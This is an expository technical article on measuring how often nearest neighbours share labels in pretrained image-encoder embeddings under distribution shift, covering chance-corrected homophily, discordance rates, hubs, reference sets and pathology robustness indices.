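# Nearest-Neighbour Label Agreement in Pretrained Image Representations under Distribution Shift

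## Encoders, classifier heads and shifted data

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "cat" or "AI-generated". Most current classifiers are neural networks with two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder f turns an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x), called the image's embedding. The head h turns the embedding into a prediction h(z), which is either a label or a score for each possible label. Many papers call the embedding a "representation" or "features".

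The usual head is linear. For each class c, it has a weight vector w_c and a constant b_c, and it scores an embedding z as w_c · z + b_c. It predicts the class with the highest score. For example, if the embedding is (0.9, 0.2), the weights are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and both constants are zero, then "cat" scores 0.9 and "dog" scores 0.2, so the head predicts "cat".

Real embeddings are longer. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) report an embedding length of 768 numbers for ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million weights. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a "token"), and updates every token at each layer using information from the others. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the whole image, and its value at the last layer is often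 used as the embedding. Other vectors can be used instead, so two people who compared "the embeddings" of one model may have compared different vectors.

Embeddings are useful because pictures with similar content tend to get similar vectors. A standard measure of that likeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

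Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling v to (8, 6) doesn't change this value, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

### Training the encoder

The oldest pretraining method is supervised. Engineers train the encoder and a head together on labelled images, often ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and then discard the head. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes how later teams scaled this up with JFT, a private set of 300 million labelled images that has since grown into the billions. Caron and colleagues object that one label reduces a picture to one concept out of a few thousand. The training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping information that the label leaves out,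 which a later task may need.

Caron and colleagues introduced DINO, a self-supervised method that trains an image encoder without labels. It uses two copies of the same network, a "student" and a "teacher". The method takes two large crops and several small ones from each training image. The student processes all of them, and the teacher processes only the large ones. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. The two networks could match perfectly by giving the same output for every image, so the method re-centres and sharpens the teacher's outputs to prevent this. During training, a small extra network called the "projection head" sits on top of the encoder. This head is unrelated to class labels, and Caron and colleagues take the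 embedding from the encoder's output, before the head.

DINOv3, from Meta, applies the same idea at a much larger scale, with 6.7 billion weights against 1.1 billion in its predecessor DINOv2. In long training runs, the class token kept improving while the patch features got worse. Siméoni and colleagues addressed this with Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between an image's patches close to those in an earlier checkpoint. This mostly helps with tasks such as segmentation, which require a prediction for every patch. Most of the training data is 1.689 billion images that the team selected from about 17 billion in public Instagram posts. The team also added images that resemble chosen benchmark datasets, and ImageNet itself. A tenth of the training batches come from ImageNet alone. Self-supervised training uses no labels, but it may still include a benchmark's images. Smaller networks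 distilled from DINOv3, or trained to imitate it, remain in wide use. For example, *UltraBench 2* (2026), a test of vision encoders on ultrasound images, includes four of them as general-purpose baselines.

Image-text training uses captions as supervision. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors in the same space, and it was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. For each batch of N pairs, training computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text, then raises the similarity of the N matching pairs and lowers that of the rest.

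A CLIP user can get a classifier head without fitting one. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns it into a vector t_c. The score of class c for an image x is cos(f(x), t_c). *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) writes the resulting classifier as a linear head on the normalised image encoder, with the text embeddings as its weight vectors. This is usually called zero-shot classification, because building the head requires no labelled images. Changing the class names gives a different head on the same encoder.

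*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two encoders and changes the objective. The model judges separately whether each combination of an image and a text in the batch belongs together, which makes about a billion yes-or-no problems per step with 32,000 pairs in a batch. The training data, WebLI, holds 10 billion images and 12 billion texts in 109 languages. Training also includes a captioning task and, for the last fifth, self-distillation and masked prediction similar to those in the DINO models, so the image-text and self-supervised families are no longer very distinct.

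### Testing a frozen encoder

To evaluate an encoder separately from its original head, researchers freeze its weights and add a simple classifier on top. A linear probe is a new linear head fitted on the frozen encoder's embeddings. With ViT-B and two classes, "real" and "generated", the probe has 768 weights and one constant to fit. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) give the intuition that a representation is good if a flat boundary can separate classes on which the encoder never trained.

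A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier needs no fitting. It stores the embeddings of a set of labelled images, finds the k closest to a new image's embedding, and takes a vote among their labels. If k is 5 and the closest five are cat, cat, dog, cat and fox, the answer is "cat". If the image does show a cat, three of the five neighbours carry the true label. Neighbour label agreement is an average of such shares, so it depends on which labelled images are searched. Caron and colleagues weight the votes by closeness and found k = 20 best in most of their runs. They added this test because linear probe results varied a good deal with settings such as the learning rate, whereas k-NN needs one pass over the data and hardly any tuning. However, the dimensions of an embedding can differ in scale, and one with large values can then dominate the distances. Across the 26 encoders that Marks and colleagues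 tested, normalising the embeddings first made no significant difference for some and greatly improved results for others, especially those that learned by filling in masked parts of images.

The same encoder can score differently under a linear probe and a k-NN vote. On ImageNet, Caron and colleagues report 77.0% for a linear probe on a small DINO transformer and 74.5% for k-NN. For SimCLR, an older self-supervised method, on a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), the figures are 69.1% and 60.7%. The probe scores 1.4 to 11.9 points higher in every self-supervised row that has both figures, so a mediocre k-NN score does not establish that an encoder lacks class information. Their table also lists two supervised encoders, each with identical probe and k-NN figures (79.3% for one and 79.8% for the other). These look more like single numbers entered twice than separate measurements, so it would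 be rash to draw conclusions about supervised training from them.

For two-class problems such as detecting generated images, many papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. If a detector gives three generated images the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real images 0.5 and 0.3, the generated image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance is 0.5, and a value well below that means the ranking is informative but reversed.

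Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. With a cut-off of 0.35, this detector gets four of the five images right. If every score is halved and the cut-off stays the same, it gets three right, but the AUROC is still 0.83. A fall in accuracy with a steady AUROC therefore suggests a problem with the threshold, which is part of the head and can be fixed by changing one number.

### Kinds of shift

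The source data are the images used to train the classifier head, and the target data are the images it later classifies. Distribution shift means that the two differ statistically. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, sort shifts by what changes in the joint distribution of images x and labels y.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the right label for any given image, p(y|x), stays the same. Sketches are the standard example. Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear head on frozen DINOv3 embeddings of ImageNet photographs. It reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs and 71.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes.

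Under label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change but the appearance of each class, p(x|y), does not. For example, deer may appear in 10% of a wildlife camera's pictures in one forest and 60% in another. A classifier head whose bias terms favour the species common in the first forest will miss some of the deer in the second.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same picture gets a different label. For example, the annotators of the source data might mark an image "AI-generated" only if a model made all of it, while the target annotators also mark photographs in which software has erased a bystander. A milder case occurs in ImageNet, whose validation photographs have a second, cleaner set of labels called ReaL. On the same photographs, the same DINOv3 head scores 88.4% against the original labels and 90.4% against ReaL.

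A change in shortcuts doesn't fit neatly into any of these definitions. A shortcut is a feature that goes along with the label in the source data without being part of what the label means. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, then grass predicts "cow", but it doesn't help identify a cow on a beach. A person would still label each picture as before, so p(y|x) is the same and this is formally covariate shift. However, the head receives only the embedding z. If z records the background strongly and the animal weakly, the share of cows among images with a "grassy" embedding might drop from 95% to 50%, so p(y|z) would change even though p(y|x) has not.

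Marks and colleagues divide shifts more coarsely into style shift (the same classes in another style) and categorical shift (mostly new classes). Categorical shift requires a new head in any case, because the old one has no output for the new classes. Shifts that keep the same classes are harder to diagnose.

### Where the fault can lie

Accuracy on the target data is one number for encoder and head together. When it falls, there are three candidate explanations:

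- The class information has left the embedding. The new cats and dogs get vectors so thoroughly mixed that no head could sort them.
- The information is still there, and the head maps it to the wrong label.
- The label now means something else, and the head is wrong only by the new definition.

These explanations can also hold together. A shift to sketches may make the embeddings of some classes overlap and only move those of others, while a new team of annotators may also redefine a category. The labels of an image's nearest neighbours mainly help distinguish between the first two explanations. If the neighbours still tend to share the image's true label after the shift, the embedding has kept some class information, regardless of the head's predictions.

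Published scores for SigLIP 2 illustrate how much accuracy can depend on the classifier head. Siméoni and colleagues fitted a linear head on ImageNet to the largest version of the encoder and got 89.1% on ImageNet but 78.6% on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs of everyday objects. Tschannen and colleagues used class names as the head for an encoder of the same size and family, and report 85.0% on ImageNet and 88.0% on ObjectNet. The fitted head is therefore better on ImageNet but about nine points worse on ObjectNet. The comparison is loose because the two teams ran the encoder at different image resolutions and may have used different lists of candidate classes. Still, it suggests that the embedding contained much of what the fitted head missed on ObjectNet.

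The diagnosis matters because refitting a classifier head takes far less computing than changing the encoder. A DINOv3 embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a linear head for 1,000 classes has about 4.1 million weights, less than a thousandth of the encoder's 6.7 billion. Anyone with the labelled images can compute the embeddings once, store them and fit as many heads as they like. The final training run for the encoder took 61,440 hours on H100 graphics processors and 47 megawatt-hours of electricity, and Siméoni and colleagues estimate that the whole project took roughly 9 million processor hours. Adjusting an existing encoder takes far less computing than training one from scratch, but it alters the embedding for every other task that relies on the same encoder. Refitting a head also requires labelled target images, and in fields such as medical imaging the labels can cost more than the computing.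 If the meaning of the label has changed, either repair first requires labels collected under the new definition.

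## Measuring how often neighbours share a label

Neighbour label agreement is an average of shares, one for each image. For an image i, leaving i itself out of the search, the share is

t_k(i) = (number of i's k nearest neighbours that share i's label) / k

The agreement of a whole dataset, T_k, is the average of t_k(i) over its n images.

T_k can be high even for an encoder that has learned nothing. If 900 of 1,000 images are natural photographs and the other 100 are synthetic, a photograph's nearest neighbours will be mostly photographs even if the vectors are random. T_k therefore needs to be compared with a chance level, which two recent papers provide in different ways.

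### Subtracting the chance level

In *FiSeR*, a study of detectors of AI-generated images, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) treat a dataset as a graph in which each image has an arrow to each of its k nearest neighbours. T_k is then the share of arrows that join two images with the same label. Network scientists call the tendency of linked nodes to share a label homophily.

Their chance level assumes random mixing, meaning that the k neighbours of an image are a random draw from the other n − 1 images. If n_s images carry the label s, then an image with that label has n_s − 1 possible matches among n − 1 candidates, so each of its neighbours matches with probability (n_s − 1)/(n − 1). A share n_s/n of all images carry the label s. Averaging over the labels gives

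T_null = Σ n_s(n_s − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The number of neighbours k drops out, and for a large dataset T_null is close to the sum of the squared class shares. The homophily score is

(T_k − T_null) / (1 − T_null)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 0 when labels are randomly mixed and 1 when every neighbour shares the image's label. It can also be negative, which means neighbours match less often than chance. This can happen when a test set pairs each photograph with a generated copy of the same scene and the encoder mostly represents the scene, because each image's nearest neighbour will then tend to be its counterpart, which has the opposite label.

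For 900 natural and 100 synthetic images, T_null is (900 × 899 + 100 × 99) / (1,000 × 999), or about 0.82. A raw agreement of 0.90 then becomes (0.90 − T_null) / (1 − T_null), which is 0.445 using the unrounded T_null. For 500 images of each kind, T_null is about 0.50 and the same raw agreement becomes about 0.80.

Zhang and colleagues checked the formula by simulation. They arranged points in the plane in rings, spirals, lines and other shapes, and fixed how many points had each label. They then shuffled the labels 200 times on each of 24 random layouts per setting. With 20 points of one label and 100 of the other, the formula gives 0.7199, and the averages over the shuffles were between 0.7197 and 0.7200 for all four combinations of shapes. The shape doesn't matter because, after a shuffle, every pair of points is equally likely to have matching labels.

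The score depends on which labels it uses. Zhang and colleagues write the formula with source labels, one for natural images and one for each generator, but the scores they report for detectors use only two labels, natural and synthetic. With 500 natural images and 100 from each of five generators, T_null is 0.50 for the two labels and 0.30 for the six. They also compute the score at every intermediate layer of a detector and report the highest. Even if no layer is informative, the highest score will usually be slightly above zero, so zero is slightly too low a baseline, although the difference should be small with thousands of images.

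A bigger weakness is that the larger class gets most of the weight in the average. Suppose the 900 photographs have an agreement of 0.99 and the 100 synthetic images 0.09. T_k is again 0.90 and the homophily score 0.445. But a synthetic image would have an agreement of 0.099 by chance, since 99 of the other 999 images are synthetic, so the synthetic images aren't clustering at all. Anyone who reports the score for an unbalanced dataset should probably also report each class's agreement and its chance level, (n_s − 1)/(n − 1).

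Subtracting the baseline also doesn't make scores comparable between datasets with different class proportions. Take an encoder for which nine in ten neighbours match when natural and synthetic images are equally common. Around a typical synthetic image, synthetic images are then nine times as dense as natural ones. Now make natural images nine times as common overall. The two factors of nine cancel, and only half of that image's neighbours match. Ignoring small corrections for the changed size of the neighbourhoods, the numbers are:

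| | 500 natural, 500 synthetic | 900 natural, 100 synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of natural images | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Agreement of synthetic images | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| T_k | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| T_null | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Homophily score | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The encoder separates the classes equally well in both columns, but the raw agreement goes up and the homophily score goes down.

### Equalising the candidates

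Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026), in *CANDOR*, change the candidates instead of correcting the result. They work mostly with chest radiographs, where a "positive" is an image that shows a given finding, such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and most images are negatives. Within a group of images acquired in the same way, for example at one site and from one view, they draw n positives and n negatives at random. For a positive image x, they compute its mean cosine similarity to its k nearest positives, c⁺(x), and to its k nearest negatives, c⁻(x). The difference is the discordance margin:

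DM(x) = c⁻(x) − c⁺(x)

The image is discordant if the margin is above zero, that is, if its nearest negatives resemble it more than its nearest positives do. In their paper, one radiograph with pneumothorax has c⁻ = 0.495 and c⁺ = 0.290, so its margin is 0.205 and it is discordant. The discordance rate D is the share of positives that are discordant, so lower is better.

If the embeddings carry no information about the finding, D should be 1/2, and the proof is short.

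1. Fix a positive image x that belongs to neither candidate set. Since the embeddings are uninformative, the positives and the negatives come from the same distribution, and all 2n candidates are interchangeable.
2. Exchange the labels of the two sets. They have the same size and interchangeable members, so every possible outcome is exactly as probable as before.
3. The exchange turns c⁺ into c⁻ and the reverse, so DM becomes −DM. A positive margin must therefore be as probable as a negative one.
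4. If t is the probability of a tie, the two probabilities add up to 1 − t, and each is (1 − t)/2. Without ties, that is 1/2.

The argument does not depend on the encoder, on how rare the finding is, or on using cosine similarity. Ties are negligible in practice, occurring in 0.002% of the chest queries. If x is in the positive set, it must be removed, leaving n − 1 positives and n negatives. This raises the chance level to at most 1/2 + k/n, or about 0.501 for k = 5 and n = 4,000.

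The exchange fails when the sets differ in size, because relabelling 100 positives and 900 negatives changes the split to 900 positives and 100 negatives. A larger pool also tends to contain better matches. Adding negatives can raise c⁻ but never lower it, because an extra negative enters the k nearest only by replacing one less similar to x.

When k = 1 and the embeddings are uninformative, each of the 1,000 candidates is equally likely to be the nearest to x, so the nearest is a negative 90% of the time and D is 0.9. Averaging over five neighbours usually raises D further, because one positive that happens to be close to x no longer decides the result. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues shuffled the labels of their radiographs, the median rate was 0.996 with all available candidates and 0.498 with equal sets. With the true labels, all 11 encoders they tested on chest radiographs had rates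 above 1/2 with unequal sets and below 1/2 with equal ones.

They also tested whether D can reach both chance level and zero. They made 200 images that differed only in a small marker defining the class, and built one encoder that ignored the marker and another that responded to it. D was 0.495 for the first encoder and 0.000 for the second.

Both corrections put an uninformative encoder at a known value. The homophily score uses every image and works for any number of classes, but the rest of its scale shifts with the class proportions, as the table above shows. Equal candidate sets remove that shift, so they suit a comparison between a rare finding and a common one. However, they leave most of the negatives unused, and the result depends slightly on which ones are drawn. Over ten redraws, the rate of a given encoder moved by at most 0.014. D also works for only two classes, and Tayebi Arasteh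 and colleagues leave a version for more classes to future work.

Sampling equally many images from each class before computing the homophily score removes its dependence on class proportions. However, the score then describes a balanced collection, while a k-NN classifier in a hospital would search an archive in which most images are negative. The chance level of older retrieval scores, such as R-precision, also varies with class proportions. For an image whose class has R other members, R-precision is the share of its R nearest neighbours that belong to the same class.

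### Agreement and k-NN accuracy

For k = 1, neighbour label agreement equals the accuracy of a k-NN classifier, provided both use the same images, because each image's share of matching neighbours is 1 if its nearest neighbour has the right label and 0 otherwise. For larger k the two can differ widely, because a majority-vote classifier is correct whenever the right label is the most common among the k neighbours, even if most of them have other labels.

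In *LocaLeJEPA*, Tandon, Borgi and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on ImageNet without labels and compared their method with an earlier one, LeJEPA. For each of the 50,000 validation images, they found the 20 nearest of 1.28 million training images and counted those of the same class. The average share of same-class neighbours was about 13% for LeJEPA, or between two and three out of 20, and 20% to 21% for the new method, or about four.

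A k-NN vote can still be correct when few neighbours share the image's label. If three of a zebra image's 20 neighbours are zebras and no other class has more than two, "zebra" wins the vote. Tandon and colleagues make this point and note that their vote also gives closer neighbours more weight. They report k-NN accuracies of roughly 33% to 40% for LeJEPA on the same three kinds of encoder, depending on the encoder and the training settings. Those figures come from later training runs than the neighbour counts, so the comparison isn't exact, but accuracy of two or three times the agreement is plausible.

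Raw agreement is close to meaningless for comparing tasks with different numbers of classes. With 1,000 classes of about equal size, random mixing gives an agreement of 0.1%, so 13% is about 130 times chance. The raw agreement of 90% in the set of 900 photographs and 100 synthetic images was only 1.1 times chance.

An encoder can have higher label agreement than another but lower accuracy. Suppose there are two classes and, under encoder A, 11 of every image's 20 nearest neighbours share its label. Agreement is 55%, and an unweighted majority vote classifies every image correctly. Under encoder B, all 20 neighbours match for half the images, but only nine match for the other half. Agreement rises to 72.5%, but the vote classifies only half the images correctly. A histogram of t_k(i) would show the difference clearly and requires no extra computation.

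The discordance rate D is closer to a measure of accuracy than of agreement. A positive is discordant if a k-NN rule that picks the candidate set with the higher mean similarity would misclassify it, so 1 − D is that rule's accuracy on positives. A narrowly misclassified positive therefore counts the same as one deep among the negatives.

Agreement also depends on how fine the labels are. In the baseline encoder with a standard vision transformer, zebras have an agreement of 0.77 and golden retrievers 0.04. The average over ImageNet's 118 dog classes is 0.07. Most of a golden retriever's neighbours are probably dogs of other breeds, which count as misses under the breed labels but would count as matches under the label "dog". A low score can therefore mean that the encoder groups images more coarsely than the labels do, even if it still places similar animals together.

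### Overlap between two encoders

Mutual-neighbour overlap sounds similar but answers a different question. It compares the neighbour lists of two encoders, X and Y, for the same images. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, define it for image i as

o_i(k) = |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

where N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the sets of i's k nearest neighbours under each encoder. If the five nearest images are a, b, c, d, e under X and c, b, a, f, g under Y, the overlap is 3/5, since order doesn't count. The overlap of a dataset is the average over its images. Gröger and colleagues use k = 10 and apply the measure to predict which pretrained models will combine well.

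The overlap formula doesn't use labels, so a high overlap between an encoder and a better-known one is no evidence that its neighbours carry the right labels. Two encoders that both sort pictures by background could have an overlap of 1 and label agreement at chance. Label agreement can also be perfect when overlap is low. For example, if a dataset has 500 cats and each encoder independently picks ten other cats at random as every cat's neighbours, label agreement for the cats is perfect, but the expected overlap is 10/499, or about 2%.

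The chance level also differs. If one encoder's lists are random with respect to the other's, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), which for k = 10 is about 1% with 1,000 images and 0.01% with 100,000. Real overlap also tends to fall as the dataset grows. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle* that if k stays at 10 while images are added, the ten nearest lie closer and closer to the query. Two encoders may agree about which images are broadly similar and still rank near-identical ones differently. In their tests with sentence encoders and last-layer vision features, overlap stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the dataset.

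### The number of neighbours, the distance and hubs

Two label agreement scores with the same k can describe neighbourhoods of very different widths, even for the same encoder, if the datasets differ in size. Twenty neighbours are 2% of a set of 1,000 images, but less than 0.002% of ImageNet's training set.

Within one dataset, a small k makes each image's share of matching neighbours noisy, and a large k includes images from beyond the local cluster. If k is larger than the class, even a perfect encoder can't reach 1. An image from a class of ten has only nine possible matches, so with k = 20 its agreement can't exceed 0.45. Zhang and colleagues average their score over k = 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, which avoids picking one value but doesn't remove this ceiling for small classes. The choice of k seems to matter little for the discordance rate on chest radiographs, where the median rate stayed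 between 0.399 and 0.435 with k from 1 to 20 and candidate sets of 250 to 4,000 images.

Shi and colleagues point out that any change to the distances that preserves their order leaves every neighbour list unchanged. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same neighbours. If the vectors have different lengths, the two measures can give different neighbours. For the query (1, 0), cosine similarity ranks (10, 1) above (0.5, 0.5), with values of 0.995 and 0.707, but Euclidean distance ranks (0.5, 0.5) first, with distances of 0.7 and 9.1. Scaling vectors to length 1 doesn't stop a dimension with very large values from dominating the distance.

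The discordance rate is more sensitive than agreement to order-preserving changes in the similarities because it averages them. Suppose k = 2, the nearest positives have similarities 0.9 and 0.1, and the nearest negatives have 0.55 and 0.55. The negatives have the higher average, 0.55 to 0.50. If the similarities are squared first, which keeps their order, the positives have the higher average, 0.41 to 0.30. Squaring leaves the chance level at 1/2 but can change the rate for an informative encoder.

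The choice of vector can matter as much as the choice of distance. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, measured how often nearest neighbours shared a class on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. The average was 0.654 for the network's raw activations and 0.713 for vectors that list how much each feature contributes to the classifier's output. Because these contribution vectors depend on the weights of the classifier's head, the higher number is not a fair measure of the encoder alone, which should be judged on vectors from before the head. The choice among those vectors also affects the result. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues replaced the class token with the average of the patch tokens, the changes in encoders' discordance rates ranged from −0.020 to +0.079.

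Hubs, which are images that appear in unusually many neighbour lists, are a less visible problem. Every image has exactly k neighbours, so images appear in k lists on average. In embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, however, the counts are often very uneven, and some images appear in no list at all. An image near the centre of the data is fairly close to everything, so it can appear in the lists of hundreds of images with which it has little in common.

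The label of a hub can change the result a lot. With 1,000 images and k = 10, there are 10,000 places in the neighbour lists. An ordinary image fills about ten of them, while a hub that appears in 300 lists fills 3%, so correcting its label could move T_k by up to three percentage points. Hubs can also leave a whole class underrepresented in the lists. In the earlier example with agreements of 0.99 and 0.09, photographs are 90% of the images but fill 98% of the places, which leaves only 2% for the synthetic images.

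Hubs don't shift either chance level, but they can make a result stray further from chance by luck. When the labels are shuffled, any fixed arrow in the graph joins two matching images with probability T_null, whether or not it points to a hub. If the embeddings are uninformative, a hub is as likely to land among the positive candidates as among the negative ones. But a single hub among the negatives can make hundreds of positives discordant at once. To account for this, one can keep the real embeddings, shuffle the labels many times and compare the true score with the whole range of shuffled scores, not only their average. A true score inside that range is no evidence of class information, even if it is above T_null.

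## Which images the neighbours are drawn from

After a distribution shift, the neighbours of a target image can come from the source data, the target data or both. The same encoder can have high label agreement with one of these reference sets and near-chance agreement with another, so a figure for "k-NN accuracy under shift" means little without a description of the images searched.

### Source, target and mixed reference sets

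Suppose a team has trained a head on photographs of animals, and the head fails on sketches. With a source reference set, the team finds each sketch's nearest neighbours among the photographs. Agreement is high if the nearest neighbours of sketched cats are photographs of cats. The photographs already have labels, so the team needs true labels only for the sketches it scores. A modest sample is enough because each sketch gets its own score. For k = 1, a random sample of 200 sketches estimates the agreement to within about seven percentage points.

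The chance level is different here, because queries and candidates no longer come from the same set. If a share p_s of the target images and a share q_s of the source images carry the label s, random mixing gives an agreement of

Σ p_s q_s

If the source data are 90% natural and 10% synthetic, and the target data are half and half, T_null is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. The source data's own T_null, 0.82, would be the wrong baseline.

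If agreement with the source set stays high on the images that the head misclassifies, the head is at fault, because the source labels and the embeddings are enough to classify those images. A k-NN vote could then replace the head without any new training labels. A low value is harder to interpret, because the sketched cats may have mixed with the sketched dogs, or all the sketches may have moved to a new region of the embedding space where the classes are still separate.

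Searching among the other sketches, a target reference set, helps to distinguish these cases. High agreement means the classes remain locally separate, so a k-NN classifier with labelled sketches would work, and a refitted head probably would too. It doesn't mean the sketches lie near photographs of the same animal. This test needs many more labels, because every candidate must have one. With 1,000 classes and k = 20, perfect agreement requires at least 21 sketches per class, or 21,000 in all. Agreement can also be high for reasons other than class, for example if one artist drew all the cats. Low agreement means class no longer determines which sketches are close, although a trained head may still find a fainter difference between classes.

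A mixed reference set contains both kinds of image. It needs a class label for every image and also a domain label, which records where the image came from (photograph or sketch, or one hospital or another). Each neighbour then falls into one of four groups:

| | Same class | Other class |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain | SS | OS |
| Other domain | SO | OO |

Label agreement is the combined share of neighbours in SS and SO. It can reach 100% with every neighbour in SS, in which case the photographs have contributed nothing and the team has in effect repeated the target test. SO neighbours share only the query's class, and OS neighbours share only its domain, so a high share of SO relative to OS suggests that class matters more to similarity, and a low share suggests that domain does. The share of neighbours from the query's own domain is also informative and requires no class labels.

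### Corrupted images

The nearest neighbours of images in one domain can all come from that same domain. *Robust Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, 2026) studies the sorting of unlabelled images when only some of the classes have labelled examples. In one experiment, Wang withheld all labels for 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and added Gaussian noise at the strongest standard level to a quarter of the unlabelled images. Under a frozen DINO encoder, the nearest neighbour of every noisy image from those 20 classes was another noisy image, compared with the 25% expected under random mixing.

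This 100% describes the domain the neighbours come from, and the noisy neighbour may well show the same kind of object. But it means a nearest-neighbour search over the mixture would never reach a clean image, however many clean labels were available.

Wang also looked for each noisy image's nearest clean image, in effect using the clean images as a source reference set. The nearest clean image had the right class for 8% of noisy images after training with SimGCD, an existing method, and for 57% after training with Robust-GCD, Wang's own method. If the clean candidates come equally from the same 20 classes, chance is 5%, only slightly below the SimGCD figure. Both methods fine-tune the last block of the DINO encoder, so neither figure applies to the frozen encoder, and each comes from a single training run.

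Results on corrupted images can look better when those images are compared only with each other. In *HOLE* (2025), Athreya and Rosen used a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 to embed 200 test images, 20 from each of the ten classes. They linked any two images closer than a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. They then repeated this with images from CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the dataset, using one type and strength of corruption at a time.

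The clean images formed 33 clusters, and those with the strongest Gaussian noise formed 128. The average share of a class in its largest cluster fell from 0.87 to 0.37. But purity, the share of images that carry the most common label in their cluster, stayed between 0.92 and 0.96 for noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression at every strength. Athreya and Rosen conclude that the classes split into more clusters but don't mix.

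Purity tends to be higher when clusters are small, though, because a cluster of one image is always pure. Under the strongest noise, the 200 images formed 128 clusters, so purity couldn't fall below 128/200, or 0.64. For the clean images, the minimum was 0.17. A rough correction is to leave out one majority image per cluster. Purity under the strongest noise was 0.95, so 190 images carried their cluster's majority label. Leaving out 128 gives 62 out of 72, or 86%. The same calculation for the clean images gives 159 out of 167, or 95%.

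The conclusion therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. The classifier's accuracy fell much further under this noise, from 95.8% to 68.3%. However, fine-tuning had already taught this encoder the ten classes, and the corrected figure leaves out the images that ended up alone, which are probably the hardest ones. The experiment also can't show whether a noisy cat image would be closer to a clean cat image than to a noisy dog image, because noisy and clean images never appear together.

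### Medical centres in tissue images

Strong artificial noise is an extreme case. Pathology has a more ordinary one, because hospitals stain and scan tissue differently and the embeddings record the difference. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 small patches from slides of five cancer types, supplied by five centres, and embedded them with ten pathology encoders. They found each patch's 50 nearest neighbours and defined a robustness index:

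R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts are totals over all patches. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only encoder above 1. UNI2-h and the original Virchow both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

However, a score of 1 is a poor reference point. With the numbers of patches that de Jong and colleagues used, a random neighbour has the same cancer type about 21% of the time and the same centre equally often, so an encoder that has learned nothing also scores 1. A neighbour that matches on both cancer type and centre adds one to each total, which also moves the ratio towards 1.

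Their analysis of errors is easier to interpret. When a k-NN vote gave the wrong cancer type, they checked which centres the neighbours that voted for it came from. They limited this to the two cancer types with patches from all five centres, so a fifth of these neighbours should come from the patch's own centre if centres don't matter. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the patch's own centre, making it an OS neighbour, in more than 95% of cases.

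PathoROB, a benchmark that Kömen and colleagues released in 2025, keeps the name of the index and changes the formula. It covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres in three datasets, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give the definition. The search skips patches from the query's own slide, and the index then uses only the neighbours that match on class or centre but not both:

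RI = SO / (SO + OS)

A tumour patch with eight SS neighbours, one SO and two OS adds one to the numerator and three to the denominator, because SS neighbours are not counted. The index runs from 0, when all counted neighbours share only the patch's centre, to 1, when they all share only its class.

Its chance level depends on the design of the dataset. With C classes and M centres, and equally many patches for every combination, random mixing gives

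RI_null = (M − 1) / (M + C − 2)

If neighbours were chosen at random, the score would be 0.5 with equal numbers of classes and centres. With two classes and five centres it would be 0.8, because far more candidates match on class alone than on centre alone. Encoders can still be compared fairly on the same dataset, but a score of 0.6 doesn't always mean that class influences the choice of neighbours more than centre does.

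The differences between encoders are too large for this to explain. Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology encoders on Camelyon, a collection of 20,400 patches of tumour and normal tissue, and added the general-purpose DINOv2 for comparison. The table shows some of their results for k = 11. It gives the accuracy of k-NN votes for the class and for the centre, averaged so that each category counts equally.

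| Encoder | Class accuracy | Centre accuracy | Robustness index | Patches that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.842 | 38% |
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 31% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.561 | 68% |
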